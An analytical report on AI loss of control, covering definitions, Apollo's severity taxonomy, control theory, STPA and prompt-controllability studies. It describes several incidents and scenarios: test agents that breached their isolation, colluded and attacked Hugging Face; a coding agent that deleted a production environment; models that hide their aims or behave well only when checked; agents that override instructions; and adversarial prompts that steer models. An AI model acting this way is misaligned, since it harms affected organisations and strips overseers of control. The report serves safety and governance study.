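In an active loss of control, an AI system undermines the people meant to direct it. In a passive loss, people stop exercising meaningful oversight, perhaps because the system is convenient or they can't keep up with it. Barrett and colleagues also distinguish a quick, overt takeover from a slow accumulation of weaknesses that ends in a loss of control.

Loss of control can be active or passive, and either kind can be sudden or gradual. Active loss is sudden if a model breaks out of a laboratory overnight, and gradual if it quietly collects access rights for a year. Passive loss is gradual if a welfare agency's staff slowly stop checking an AI system's decisions. It is sudden if a government in a military crisis hands decisions to an AI system within days because human officers are too slow.

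In *Signals in the Noise*, Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues (2026) studied how outsiders might detect a loss of control, and interviewed 14 experts. They found that passive loss of control can happen without any evasion by the AI. As agents prove useful, operators read the agents' outputs less critically, lose track of what they have done, and hand over authority they never meant to give.

This process is hard to recognise from the outside. Suppose officials reject one in twenty of a system's decisions in its first year and one in five hundred in its third. Either the system has improved or the officials have stopped reading its decisions, and the rejection rate alone can't show which.

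Bollinger and colleagues treat AI systems that exceed their intended limits inside an institution as the nearer-term concern, because this requires only existing capabilities. Their example is from December 2025, when Amazon's cloud business gave a coding agent a routine bug to fix. The agent, working as designed, chose to delete and rebuild the production environment as the most efficient solution, which caused a 13-hour outage.

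People can also give up control on purpose. The Singapore Consensus warns that someone might deliberately release highly autonomous agents, and cites the projects Conway and Moltbook as evidence that existing agents can pursue goals with considerable independence. Some earn cryptocurrency to pay their running costs. If such an agent became impossible to stop, it would be because its owner wanted it to run without control, not because the AI rebelled or its overseers were negligent.

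The best-known account of gradual loss is *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) by Jan Kulveit and colleagues. They argue that economies, governments and cultures have served human interests partly because they depended on people as workers, taxpayers, soldiers and audiences. If AI systems take over these roles, institutions will depend less on people, and people will have less power to make institutions serve their interests. This could happen even if every AI system does exactly what its operator asks.

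Current laws would have trouble with that scenario. SB 53 measures catastrophic risk by the damage from "a single incident", but gradual disempowerment happens without one. The EU Code might not cover it either, because humans might still be able to shut down any particular model even if they couldn't manage without all of them at once. The Safety Report's wording fits better, because regaining control would be extremely costly for a society that could switch off its AI systems only by wrecking its economy. But the report limits its discussion to active loss of control and treats some of the passive scenarios elsewhere, as a risk to human autonomy. The Singapore Consensus covers both active and passive loss, and cites Kulveit and colleagues on gradual loss.

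Delegating decisions isn't a loss of control as long as people can take them back on terms they are willing to accept. People leave their pensions to fund managers and their health to doctors, and nobody calls this losing control. Kulveit and colleagues fear that people will lose the ability to take decisions back on such terms before anyone notices. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* also describes loss of control as more likely to emerge gradually than all at once. It grades severity by level, and at level 5 corrective measures no longer work.

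### Apollo's three degrees

Stix and colleagues also prefer to describe loss of control in degrees rather than give it a single definition. They place each scenario on two axes, severity and persistence. Severity is how many people an event affects and how badly. Persistence is how hard it is to interrupt the harm, which includes stopping the AI system from doing more damage and halting what it has already started.

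The taxonomy has three categories. A "deviation" causes some harm or inconvenience but is fairly easy to contain. "Bounded" loss of control does great damage and is difficult, and perhaps very costly, to contain. "Strict" loss of control is permanent and as severe as possible, with human extinction as the standard example.

Stix and colleagues reviewed 130 works to see where real discussions fall on these axes. They found 40 scenarios that met at least one of four governance definitions of loss of control, but only 12 were concrete enough for an estimate of economic damage. Of these 12, four end in human extinction, two involve engineered pandemics, and two involve the disruption of critical infrastructure. The other four are a war, a cybersecurity incident, an economic disruption and a case of mass manipulation.

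The chart converts each estimate into a score from 0 to 100 on a logarithmic scale:

score = 100 × log₁₀(damage in dollars) / log₁₀(550 trillion)

A loss of $1 million scores about 41, and a loss of $550 trillion, the figure for extinction, scores 100. Deviations end at a score of about 62, which corresponds to $1.4 billion. Stix and colleagues took that boundary from a 2011 US government risk assessment, which treated a cyberattack on data as a national-level event if it caused losses of $1 billion or more, and adjusted the figure for inflation.

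The cheapest of the 12 scenarios costs about $30 billion, more than twenty times the upper limit for a deviation. So none of them is a deviation, although nearly every real incident so far would presumably be one. The position of the boundary is also debatable. The 2011 assessment from which Apollo took it used a threshold of only $100 million for floods, earthquakes and cyberattacks on physical infrastructure. If an AI system caused $500 million of damage to a power grid, the incident would therefore be a deviation on Apollo's chart but a national-level event in the 2011 assessment.

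A more serious problem is that the chart uses the same dollar estimate for both severity and persistence, so all 12 scenarios lie on the diagonal. Stix and colleagues acknowledge this but argue that the two are nearly equivalent for these scenarios, citing evidence that longer blackouts, heatwaves and recessions cost more than shorter ones. However, that evidence compares events of the same kind. A harmless program that nobody can ever remove and a ten-minute market crash may cost the same amount, and the chart would then put them at the same point, even though its two axes were meant to separate such cases.

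The estimates are also rough. Half come from existing studies of similar disasters, and Stix and colleagues calculated the other half themselves, usually assuming that the event happens in the United States. They suggest that later work could measure effects on health or wellbeing instead. They also note that extinction is unusually easy to price, which may explain why it makes up a third of the sample. They leave out gradual disempowerment because it is too uncertain. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* adds the possibility of a permanent loss of control without extinction, such as a lasting dystopia. This might well count as strict loss of control, but it seems very hard to price.

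The categories are more useful than the chart because they let an official describe the deleted database as a deviation without deciding whether it belongs in the same class as human extinction.

Apollo's practical advice doesn't depend on the estimates either. Because researchers understand little about which capabilities and tendencies lead to loss of control, Stix and colleagues recommend acting on a system's surroundings. Developers and governments can decide where to use the system, what tools and resources it can access, and what it is authorised to do. The Safety Report lists much the same factors.

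Stix and colleagues also make the bolder claim that society is very unlikely to avoid a loss-of-control threat forever. They argue that economic and strategic pressure will put powerful systems into important roles with wide permissions, where a misaligned goal or an ordinary malfunction could set off a loss of control, and that nobody can guarantee malfunctions won't happen. Their argument is persuasive about malfunctions, but most of them would be deviations. The conclusion depends on how often a malfunction would be worse than a deviation, which Stix and colleagues deliberately don't estimate.

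### What aviation can measure

Stix and colleagues checked whether any definitions of "loss of control" from older industries would suit AI. In car safety, the phrase can mean that a vehicle rotates away from its driver's intended path. In cybersecurity, it can refer to unauthorised access to personal data. Nuclear regulators use it for both runaway chain reactions and missing radioactive material. Stix and colleagues concluded that these meanings were too varied to help much, and that none of the industries had yet had to deal with an agent that might itself cause the loss.

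Aviation, by contrast, has numerical criteria for loss of control. The term means that an aircraft departs from its intended flight path in a way the crew can't readily correct. Training guidance for airline pilots has traditionally described an "upset" as an unintended pitch of more than 25 degrees nose up or 10 degrees nose down, a bank of more than 45 degrees, or an airspeed that is wrong for the conditions. Wilborn and Foster (2004), in *Defining Commercial Transport Loss-of-Control*, proposed a test for loss of control itself. They defined five envelopes, or safe ranges, for quantities such as the angle of the airflow, the aircraft's attitude, the load on its structure and its response to the pilot's commands. Under their test, an aircraft that leaves three or more of these envelopes has lost control.

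Such criteria are possible because a few quantities describe an aircraft's motion, and flight recorders store them continuously. Wind tunnels and flight tests show the conditions under which an aircraft stops responding normally. A flight also has an intended path to compare with the actual one.

An AI agent has no agreed equivalent of bank angle, but parts of the policy definitions could still be measured. The easiest to measure is probably the EU Code's "shut down". A regulator could record how often a stop order works and how many seconds the system takes to stop everywhere. "Reliably direct" is much harder to measure, because someone must first specify what the system was supposed to do in enough detail to recognise a departure.

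Aviation also distinguishes loss of control from a crash. A crew that recovers from a stall at 20,000 feet has had a loss of control, and investigators can learn from it even though everyone on board is safe. The EU Code is closer to aviation on this point than SB 53 or the Safety Report are.

### The Hugging Face incident

Between 11 and 13 July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into Hugging Face's systems. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. On 20 July, OpenAI found that its agents had probably carried out the attack, and it moved to contain them, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026) and reporting by Fortune.

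METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, published an independent investigation on 26 August. It found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR concluded that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to work out how the test was scored, rather than to steal the answers. Axios reported in August that OpenAI had also paused part of its training for two weeks.

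Whether this was a loss of control depends on which definition one uses.

| Definition | Does the incident count? | What decides it |
|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | Probably | OpenAI couldn't reliably direct the agents, though it could act against them once it knew |
| Hawley–Blumenthal bill | Yes, on a literal reading | The agents went beyond the intended scope of the test |
| RAND | Arguably | Oversight failed, but were the consequences "potentially catastrophic"? |
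| SB 53 | Not as a loss of control | The public accounts mention no death or injury |
| International AI Safety Report | No | Regaining control was neither impossible nor, as far as anyone has reported, extremely costly |
| Singapore Consensus | No | OpenAI had a clear way to regain control |
| Apollo's taxonomy | As a deviation | No published estimate puts the damage near $1.4 billion |

In Europe, *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) requires the companies that have signed it to report a serious cybersecurity breach within five days of learning, or having good reason to suspect, that their model was involved, however loss of control is defined. The duty covers the whole life of a model, including testing. A signatory that made the connection on 20 July would have had until 25 July. This seems sensible, since it is much easier to establish within five days whether a serious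 breach occurred than whether the company lost control.

In California, the clause on deception is most likely to apply, though whether it does is arguable. It covers a model that uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit that behaviour, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk. OpenAI was testing for hacking rather than deception, so the exception for tests might not apply. The unauthorised messages suggest that the agents got around at least one restriction, but they may have done so without deceiving anyone.

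Stuart Russell holds that events like this one are already losses of control, and there is a good case for his view. For at least two days, hundreds of agents were doing something that nobody had asked for and that their developer would have stopped if it had known. OpenAI took another week to establish that the agents were its own. If a pilot were unable to direct an aircraft for that long, people would call it a loss of control without waiting for a crash report.

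The opposing view is that when people contain an incident, control has worked, even if late. The Safety Report explicitly separates AI systems that behave in unintended ways today from scenarios in which humans can't recover, or can do so only at extreme cost. This distinction is useful because if every contained failure counted as a loss of control, the phrase would no longer be an effective warning about failures that nobody can contain.

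Both sides can accept the same facts about July. Russell uses "loss of control" for a period of time, which can end, while the Safety Report uses it for an outcome. Russell's usage seems better for incident reporting, because regulators need to hear about periods without control that ended well. For emergency powers, the Safety Report's stricter meaning is safer, since a government that could invoke them whenever an AI deleted a database would have far too much discretion.

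The July incident also makes some of the evidence behind the stricter view out of date. In February 2026 the Safety Report judged that current systems fell short of the capabilities that loss of control would require. It also said that evidence of collusion between agents was still limited, and that models that undermined oversight in laboratory tests usually failed in basic ways or got caught. Five months later, about 700 agents took part in an attack on a real company. They were caught, which is consistent with the report's findings, but Hugging Face disclosed the attack before OpenAI had worked out that its agents were responsible.

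The choice of definition also affects how much evidence there seems to be. In June 2026 Bollinger and colleagues wrote that nobody had confirmed a real-world loss of control, although the Loss of Control Observatory project had already documented hundreds of incidents of worrying behaviour. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (October 2026) found only "weak plausibility" for loss-of-control scenarios, but concluded that this justified continued monitoring. Public bodies have to divide limited resources between this risk and others, and they already do so differently. South Korea's AI Safety Institute includes loss of control in its mandate, while the equivalent US centre concentrates on risks such as cyberattacks and chemical, biological and nuclear weapons.

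## The case for applying formal control theory to AI models

Regulators want to know whether people can reliably direct an AI model. Since the 1960s, engineers have had a mathematical theory of when a system can be directed, and some researchers want AI safety to adopt it.

The most ambitious proposal is Perrier's position paper *Out of Control*, which argues that formal control theory should be central to alignment research, a term he uses broadly enough to include AI control. In his view, the field lacks proofs that hold beyond the conditions of each test. It also lacks a common language for describing what researchers are controlling and how one safeguard affects another, though they work at every level from computer chips to legislation.

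Control engineers do better on both counts. For example, the 2-unit limit on how far an opponent could keep the cart from its target holds for every sequence of pushes the opponent could make, including those nobody has tried.

Limits of this kind can also be combined. If one component amplifies a disturbance at most twofold and the next at most threefold, the pair amplifies it at most sixfold. Nobody has such a rule for a model that refuses 95% of dangerous requests, followed by a filter that catches 95% of dangerous answers. Together they let through 0.25% of dangerous requests if they fail independently, but 5% if they fail on the same requests.

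Perrier argues that control theory can help estimate how much control people have over an AI system, even one that is hard to formalise, and that risk assessments need such estimates. He doesn't claim that the theory fits AI perfectly, and he wants it to supplement existing methods. His main emphasis is on stochastic control, which accepts randomness and aims for a high probability of safety instead of certainty. This suits language models because their outputs are usually partly random.

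### Ten layers

To give researchers a common map, Perrier divides an AI system and its surroundings into ten layers, each with its own measurements and controls.

| Layer | Example of a measurement | Example of a control |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Physical infrastructure | Temperature, power use | Changing a chip's voltage and speed |
| 2. System software | Memory use, network traffic | Isolating a program from the rest of the machine |
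| 3. AI framework | Size of training updates | Capping updates that grow too large |
| 4. Model architecture | Number of parameters | Choosing the network's design |
| 5. Training process | Error on data held back from training | Choosing the data and the objective |
| 6. Behavioural output | Toxicity of answers | Filtering answers |
| 7. Interpretability | Effect of altering an internal part | Editing the model |
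| 8. Preference and reward | Human ratings | Training the model on those ratings |
| 9. Multi-agent and social | Rate of cooperation between agents | Setting rules and incentives |
| 10. Societal impact | Incident reports, economic data | Laws and audits |

Each layer should guarantee something that the layer above can rely on. For example, if the training process guaranteed that a model's parameters would stay within a certain region, the designer of an output filter could plan for only that region. Corrections also pass from higher layers to lower ones, as when harm to society leads a developer to change the training data.

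The stack is a useful checklist, but the guarantees between layers are mostly missing where they matter. An operating system can guarantee that a program will use no more than a set amount of memory, while a training process can guarantee a low average error, from which we can infer very little about the worst thing the model might do. Perrier acknowledges that well-understood methods dominate only in layers 1 to 4, and that the layers where a model learns are only partly observable.

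The stack also mixes two meanings of "control". Perrier sorts controls into preventive, detective, corrective and directive types, a scheme auditors use for company procedures. A law against some use of AI is a control in that sense. It becomes feedback control only if somebody measures its effect and adjusts the law in response.

### A toy model of training

Perrier demonstrates his approach on layers 5 and 6. Let w be the list of the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, and let y be a single score for its behaviour, such as toxicity. Then

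w(t+1) = w(t) − u(t) + ξ(t)

y(t) = cᵀw(t) + v(t)

Here u is the developer's update, and ξ is the random error from basing each update on only a small sample of the data. The list c gives each weight's contribution to the score, and v is measurement noise. This is the linear model from the first section with noise added. A is the identity matrix, so the weights stay the same unless u or ξ changes them.

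The developer chooses target weights, w\*, a penalty for distance from them, and a penalty for large updates. A standard calculation then gives the best feedback rule. For a single weight and two equal penalties, that rule removes about 62% of the remaining gap at each step. Without noise, a weight that starts 3 units from its target would be 1.15 units away after one step and 0.44 after two.

If the controller can't read the weights directly, it can estimate them from the scores with a Kalman filter, an observer designed for noisy measurements. By the separation principle, the developer can design the filter and the feedback rule separately and still get the lowest expected cost. This gives a guarantee that spans two layers, which Perrier says alignment research lacks.

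However, the toy example takes the hard part of alignment as given. A real developer can change any of a model's weights at will, but nobody knows which weights would make the model safe (w\*) or what each weight contributes to its behaviour (c). A developer who knew w\* could copy it into the model in one step and would hardly need a controller.

Perrier avoids part of this problem when he joins the two layers, because the target there is a score, y\*, instead of a set of weights. Developers already do something similar when they train models on human ratings. *When control meets large language models* (Nosrati, Tepljakov and colleagues, 2026) describes this training as a control loop in which the ratings are the signal and the learning algorithm is the controller. Such a loop needs no w\*, but it is only as good as the ratings, and it doesn't supply c, which in a real network changes as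 the weights change.

Even in the toy example, the single score can't determine every weight, just as the speedometer could not determine the cart's position. Because A is the identity, every reading measures the same combination of weights. Suppose there are two weights and the score depends only on the first. Noise makes the second drift, no reading shows it, and the uncertainty about it grows at every step. Perrier's formula for the filter assumes that this uncertainty levels off, so it has no solution if the noise moves the weights in more than one independent direction.

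The developer cares about the score, not the weights, and the readings do track the score. But this answers the objection only if the score covers everything that could go wrong.

### Perrier's answers to objections

Perrier answers several objections to his programme. The most obvious is that language models are too big and nonlinear for control theory, with billions of parameters and behaviour that nobody designed. He replies that stochastic and robust control are designed for uncertain systems, and that a rough model can still give useful limits. Many practical controllers also avoid heavy computation by planning only a few steps ahead.

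This shows that suitable tools exist, but not that AI models meet their conditions. A controller that plans a few steps ahead needs a model of the system it controls that is roughly accurate for those steps. Robust control needs a limit on that model's error, and nobody has established one for a large language model.

Perrier proposes analysing interacting AI systems as players in a dynamic game, which could show whether they would drift into conflict or collude against people, but he concedes that the equations may be very hard to solve. A simple grid method that divides each variable into ten values needs a million points for six variables and a trillion for twelve.

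Another objection comes from Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Formal control needs a precise objective, and a model may satisfy the objective while defeating its purpose. Perrier replies that this applies to every kind of optimisation. That is correct but doesn't help him, since he presents precise objectives as one of control theory's advantages. He also replies that worst-case methods can allow for attempts to exploit the objective, which works for exploits that the designer has thought to include.

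Some researchers would rather study a model's internal workings, which Perrier welcomes as a source of better models for control. Others prefer to learn from experiments and gradual deployment. Perrier doesn't oppose experiments, but wants a formal framework to guide them. This is his most convincing reply, because researchers have been running experiments of that kind since 2023.

### A conversation as a control system

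These experiments study a trained model in use, without changing its weights. A language model takes the text so far, produces the next token (a word or part of a word), adds it to the text and repeats the process. Because the weights are fixed, the text so far is everything about the past that affects what comes next, so it is the state in Kalman's sense. The user's prompt is the input, and the output is whatever the researcher chooses to measure, such as the last word or the length of the answer.

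Unlike the cart's state, the model's state is a sequence of tokens, so it changes in discrete steps and grows as the conversation continues. A push and the cart's own motion affect its state at the same time, whereas each new token comes from either the user or the model.

In early 2023, users got a popular chatbot to make statements that readers found spooky or outrageous. In *Taming AI Bots*, Soatto, Tabuada and colleagues (2023) asked whether a user could steer a chatbot into any state. Almost all possible sequences of tokens are gibberish, so they considered only "meaningful" sentences, defined as those someone could assemble from pieces of text on the internet. They also treated sentences with the same meaning as one. They call a model controllable if every meaningful sentence has some starting text that almost certainly leads to it within a limited number of steps.

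They proved that a user can control the last few tokens of a conversation only if the right earlier text can make the model produce any token. Control is guaranteed if one well-chosen earlier token can always determine the next one. They concluded that well-trained chatbots are controllable, but assumed without proof that such models meet a similar condition for meanings rather than tokens. They called the work a provisional first attempt.

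In *What's the Magic Word?*, Bhargava, Looi and colleagues (2023) criticized the restriction to meaningful text. They found the results hard to apply in practice because real users can type gibberish, which may have an effect. They therefore allowed any prompt of up to ten tokens and looked for ones that would make a model produce a chosen next token after a passage from Wikipedia.

When the target was the token that actually came next in the passage, the researchers found a working prompt more than 97% of the time in all three models they tested. For the 75 tokens that a model ranked as most likely, the success rate was at least 85%. When targets were drawn evenly from the whole vocabulary, the rate fell to 46% for the one model whose result they report in detail. But prompts of four tokens or fewer sometimes made one of the least likely tokens the most likely.

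These percentages are lower limits, because a failed search doesn't prove that no prompt exists. They also concern a single token, and making a model write a particular paragraph is much harder.

### Apple's measurements

The most thorough study of this kind is *GenCtrl*, by Cheng, Amo Alonso and colleagues (2026) at Apple and two universities. They point out that people who try to control a model's output usually assume that the model is controllable, and they offer a way to check whether it is.

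The reachable set of a starting text x₀ contains every output that some sequence of prompts can produce from it by turn t:

R(x₀, t) = { y : some inputs u(0), …, u(t−1) lead from x₀ to output y }

The model is controllable on a set of outputs if it can reach every output in the set from any starting text. Kalman defined controllability for states, but this definition uses outputs, so two different texts count as the same result if they are equally formal. This requirement is weaker than Kalman's but closer to what users want.

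Cheng and colleagues relax the definition in three ways to make it testable. They divide a continuous output into bins, because there may be no prompt that gives a formality score of exactly one third. They ignore bins whose probability is below a threshold p. They count a bin as controllable if at least 90% of starting texts can reach it.

The number of samples required follows from a short argument. If a bin has probability at least p, one random dialogue misses it with probability at most 1 − p, and m independent dialogues all miss it with probability at most (1 − p)ᵐ. With N bins, the chance of missing at least one is no more than N(1 − p)ᵐ. Setting this equal to the acceptable risk of error, δ, and solving for m gives

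m ≥ max(N, log(δ/N) / log(1 − p))

With 10 bins, a 5% risk of error and p = 0.05, this comes to 104 dialogues. Cheng and colleagues checked the result on a real model by repeating the estimate 200 times. The guarantee held, and about 40 dialogues would have been enough.

Testing controllability takes more dialogues, because the researchers must repeat the procedure from many starting texts and keep only the bins reached from every one. With the study's settings, ten bins require about 60 starting texts with about 200 dialogues each, or about 12,000 dialogues in total.

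The argument requires no knowledge of how the model works, and it holds for any model whose outputs lie within a limited range. This makes it a good answer to the objection that language models are too complex for formal guarantees. Control theory defines what to measure, but the guarantee itself comes from the statistics of random sampling and uses no equation for the model's dynamics.

### What the models could do

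Cheng and colleagues tested three small language models with three or four billion parameters each, SmolLM3-3B, Qwen3-4B and Gemma3-4B. In the main task, they prompted a model to write a story at a given level of formality between 0 and 1, and a separate neural network scored the story's formality. If the score did not match the requested level, they gave the model both levels and had it try again, for up to five turns.

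Without examples, none of the models was fully controllable. The table shows the results when the first prompt included five examples.

| Task | Result |
|---|---|
| A story of a given formality | Qwen3-4B and Gemma3-4B covered the whole range by the fifth turn; SmolLM3-3B did not |
| A text of 1 to 10 characters | Gemma3-4B did best and covered 80% of the lengths |
| A sentence with a given average word length, from 2 to 10 letters | Gemma3-4B covered 61% of the range, SmolLM3-3B 18% and Qwen3-4B 7% |
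| An even or an odd number | Only Qwen3-4B was fully controllable |

No model did well on every task, and success on one task didn't predict success on another. Cheng and colleagues conclude that controllability is "surprisingly fragile". Larger models did better. But when the researchers asked Qwen models for a given level of formality without giving examples, even the 14-billion-parameter model missed by about 0.25 on average, compared with 0.33 for random answers. With five examples, the much smaller Qwen3-4B typically missed by only 0.09.

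Feedback did not always help Qwen3-4B reach the requested level of formality. When asked for a formality of 25.65%, the model scored 12.27% on its first attempt and 25.24% on its second. When the target was 96.31%, its first attempt scored 99.72%. The model was then told several times that its answer was too formal, but its scores stayed above 99.6%, and it eventually repeated an earlier sentence.

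Image generators had similar trouble. The best of them, FLUX-s, was off by an average of 3.5 objects when prompts asked for a number from 0 to 20. Two generators produced images at every level of colour saturation, but the level was almost unrelated to the one requested. The main text of *GenCtrl* describes saturation as not controllable, while a caption calls these two generators "theoretically controllable". Both descriptions make sense because each level can be reached with some prompt, but a user who wants a particular level has no practical way to get it.

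The verdicts of "not controllable" deserve some caution. Cheng and colleagues write that their method never wrongly excludes a controllable bin, but this doesn't follow from their definition. Suppose 95% of starting texts can reach a bin, which is enough for the bin to count as controllable. A sample of 60 starting texts will include at least one that can't reach it about 95% of the time, and a single failure is enough to exclude the bin. So the test is stricter than the definition, which may explain part of the apparent fragility but not the large average errors.

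Cheng and colleagues stress that the results also apply only to the prompts, starting texts and scoring methods in their study. Nearly all of their prompts follow fixed templates. They confirmed by hand that some input could produce the extreme levels of formality, including levels that a model didn't reach in the tests.

This also explains why *GenCtrl* found models hard to control while Bhargava and colleagues found them easy to influence. *GenCtrl* tested ordinary requests, whereas Bhargava and colleagues searched for the most effective prompts. Someone who searches for such prompts may be able to influence a model that ordinary users struggle to control.

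### Rare behaviour

The threshold p matters a great deal for safety because the method gives no guarantee about behaviours rarer than p. At p = 0.05, it may miss a behaviour that occurs in 4% of dialogues. If a dangerous behaviour occurs once in a million dialogues, a test of 104 dialogues has about a 1 in 10,000 chance of catching it. In a service with 100 million conversations a day, the behaviour would occur about 100 times a day.

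Lowering p to one in a million, with the same 10 bins and 5% risk of error, raises the requirement from 104 dialogues to about 5.3 million. For outputs that are hard to divide up, Cheng and colleagues suggest using just two bins, safe and unsafe. That would still take 3.7 million dialogues, because the total grows only logarithmically with the number of bins but almost in proportion to 1/p. Repeating the test from enough starting texts to establish controllability would take more than 600 million dialogues.

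A large company could run five million short conversations, but it would struggle to run as many hours-long agent tasks, where an agent can do the most damage.

The method is also easy to misapply. In a worked example on toxicity, *GenCtrl* gives a minimum of 2,204 samples, but its formula gives 5,073. With 2,204 samples, the formula's upper bound on the risk of error is 88% instead of the intended 5%.

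Even a properly drawn sample measures how likely a behaviour is only for the kinds of prompts the tester draws. A behaviour that appears once in a million ordinary conversations may appear every time for a user who knows what to type. And if a misaligned model can recognise tests, it may look harmless in all of five million test conversations.

### Controllable by whom?

Controllability is not the same as safety. Under Kalman's definition, controllability depends on whether some input can bring a system to a given state, regardless of who supplies the input. If prompts can bring a model to any state, a hostile user can bring it to a harmful one. A model that answers every request with "no" is almost completely uncontrollable, but it is safer than one that will write anything.

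In 2023, Soatto and colleagues warned that an adversary could exploit a controllable chatbot, and recommended safeguards on both its inputs and outputs. The designer can use the same controllability to steer the chatbot away from harmful states, a task they compared to planning a robot's path around obstacles.

A developer wants legitimate instructions to have a large reachable set, meaning the set of outputs they can produce, and an attacker's instructions to have a small one. An aircraft designer can keep attackers away from the controls by locking the cockpit door, but a language model usually receives both kinds of instruction as text in the same conversation. Controllability also doesn't guarantee that the model will stop when someone orders it to, which is a matter of runtime authority. Nor does it rule out scheming, since a scheming model could still write a story with exactly the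 requested formality.

For safety, the most valuable result would be a proof that no prompt can make a model produce a dangerous output. Training a model until such outputs are very unlikely isn't enough, because Bhargava and colleagues showed that a short prompt can sometimes make a very unlikely token the most likely one.

One proven impossibility result concerns a single layer of self-attention, the mechanism a language model uses to combine information from different tokens. The layer's output is a mixture of contributions from the existing text and from the prompt. If the existing text's contribution moves the output too far from the desired result, no prompt of a given length can offset it. Anyone with access to the weights can calculate the threshold.

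This is close to the kind of guarantee Perrier wants because it covers every prompt up to that length, including untested ones. But a language model has many such layers with other components between them, and Bhargava and colleagues left open whether the result extends to larger parts of a model. The threshold also rises in proportion to prompt length, so the theorem rules out fewer outputs as an attacker's prompt gets longer.

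## The case from system safety and cybernetics: organisations as control loops

In tests of whether a prompt can steer a chatbot, the model is the plant. Some safety engineers instead define the plant as the whole operation that a model belongs to, such as a bank's lending department. The controllers are then the staff who run the operation, the company that employs them and the regulator that supervises the company. If these engineers are right, control theory can help with AI even though nobody can write down equations for a large model, because the most important control loops consist of people and procedures.

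The loops form a hierarchy. Staff watch an AI system and adjust it, managers watch the staff, and a regulator watches the company. Each level sends instructions down and gets reports back. Much like the cart's controller, a level can fail because the reports it gets are wrong or because its instructions have no effect.

### Accidents in which nothing breaks

The engineer Nancy Leveson set out a full version of this view in *Engineering a Safer World* (2012). Her accident model, STAMP (System-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes), is based on safety constraints, the limits a system must stay within to be safe. An accident happens when the controls on the system fail to keep it within those limits. Barrett and colleagues, who applied STAMP to AI in December 2025, point out that this makes every such accident a loss of control.

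Older methods of hazard analysis mostly identify parts that might break. They work well for machines with fixed behaviour, but an AI system may change as it learns, and accidents can happen even when every part works. The coding agent that deleted an Amazon production environment in December 2025 was working as designed. An analyst using STAMP would look for the fault in the controls that let a routine repair take down the service.

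According to Barrett and colleagues, Leveson also found that controls often weaken over time. An organisation that hasn't had an accident becomes complacent, and its staff keep working from an outdated picture of the system. Weaknesses build up until an event exposes several at once. Leveson thinks investigators should ask how the organisation let its controls weaken, and that concentrating on the event is a mistake.

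Barrett and colleagues recommend regular audits, and procedures to stop each change to the system from introducing weaknesses. These can reveal problems before anything goes wrong.

### The four steps of STPA

STAMP comes with a method called System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) for finding hazards in advance. Barrett and colleagues demonstrate it on an invented case in which an intelligence agency has legal access to the chats of people it suspects of planning terrorism, and an AI agent reads them. When the agent detects a plan for a bombing, it alerts a human intelligence officer. Other people oversee the whole operation.

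Analysts first name the losses and the hazards. A loss is a harm that the system's stakeholders won't accept, here a bomb exploding in a crowded area. A hazard is a state of the system that leads to a loss if conditions are bad enough, here a bomb threat that nobody has identified. The agency can't control whether someone plans an attack, but it can do something about the hazard.

The second step is to map the control structure. The "controlled process", STAMP's term for the plant, includes both the AI agent and the officer who receives its alerts. The overseers get feedback by checking samples of flagged and unflagged chats and comparing the agent's flags with threats they learn about from other sources. They can update the agent, change which terms it looks for, or add another check before anyone acts on a flag.

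In the third step, analysts list the unsafe control actions, of which STPA recognises four types.

| Type of unsafe control action | Example from the chat-monitoring case |
|---|---|
| Nobody acts when action is needed | The overseers leave a faulty agent in service |
| Someone acts when no action is needed | They update an agent that was working well and introduce new errors |
| The action comes at the wrong time | They withdraw a faulty agent too late |
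| The action lasts too long or not long enough | They withdraw the agent but put it back because they wrongly believe it is now safe |

On the list, a needless correction is as serious as a missing one, because a correction can make an error worse. In the cart example, a rule that always pushed the cart toward its target made it swing further and further away.

The fourth step is to work out why someone might take each unsafe action, or why a sound instruction might not take effect. Analysts reason backward from the hazard to its possible causes, because reasoning forward from every possible cause would produce too many cases to manage.

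### Where the loop can fail

Barrett and colleagues' main contribution is a set of prompts for this last step. They went through the parts of a control loop and asked how the presence of an advanced AI could make each one fail.

| Part of the loop | What can go wrong | Example from the chat-monitoring case |
|---|---|---|
| Controller: rules for acting | Rules are missing, vague or outdated, or people relax them too soon | The overseers rely on the agent so much that they keep using it despite its errors |
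| Controller: process model | People have a false picture of the AI's goals or abilities | They don't realise that suspects have adopted new code words |
| Actuator | An instruction arrives late or has no effect | An update waits for approval while suspects change how they write |
| Sensor | Feedback is missing, late or false | The agent behaves well only on the chats it expects the overseers to check |
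| Controlled process | The AI doesn't do what the instruction requires | An agent trained to value privacy won't flag chats if that would identify someone |

The process model is the controller's understanding of what it controls, and Barrett and colleagues list six ways it can be wrong. People may think that training rewarded one goal when it rewarded a slightly different one, or that the AI model learned the rewarded goal when it learned another. The model may have hidden its aims during testing. People may think it is less capable than it is, so that their safeguards are too weak, or more capable, so that they give it work it can't do. Finally, the model's surroundings may have changed since training without anyone noticing.

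Here the organisational view has a counterpart in control theory. Kalman's observer also relies on a model of the plant, but it corrects its estimates at every step. An organisation may go for years without comparing what its staff believe about a system with how it actually behaves.

Other causes have no counterpart in the equations, which include no incentive to keep the cart moving. Barrett and colleagues describe controllers who know that they should take an AI system offline but don't, because the company earns money from it, a public service depends on it, or they have staked their reputations on it.

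In some of the scenarios, an AI agent disobeys for good reasons. In one, the agent discovers patterns that reveal bomb plots better than the terms its overseers chose, and starts to use them instead. The overseers notice that it isn't flagging some chats that contain their terms, so they "correct" it, which makes it worse at finding plots. In another, the agent refuses to flag a term because the false alarms would overwhelm the officers.

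Barrett and colleagues trace these failures partly to the overseers' incomplete process model. That is fair, but it doesn't help the overseers much, because an agent that ignores an instruction looks the same to them whether or not its motives are bad. A safer design would have the agent flag the term as instructed and warn the overseers about the false alarms, so that they could withdraw the instruction themselves.

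Analysts can also read the table from cause to effect. A safety engineer starts with a hazard and looks for its causes, but a policymaker may want to start with a property of AI, such as deception, and see which failures a rule against it might prevent.

### What the analysis leaves out

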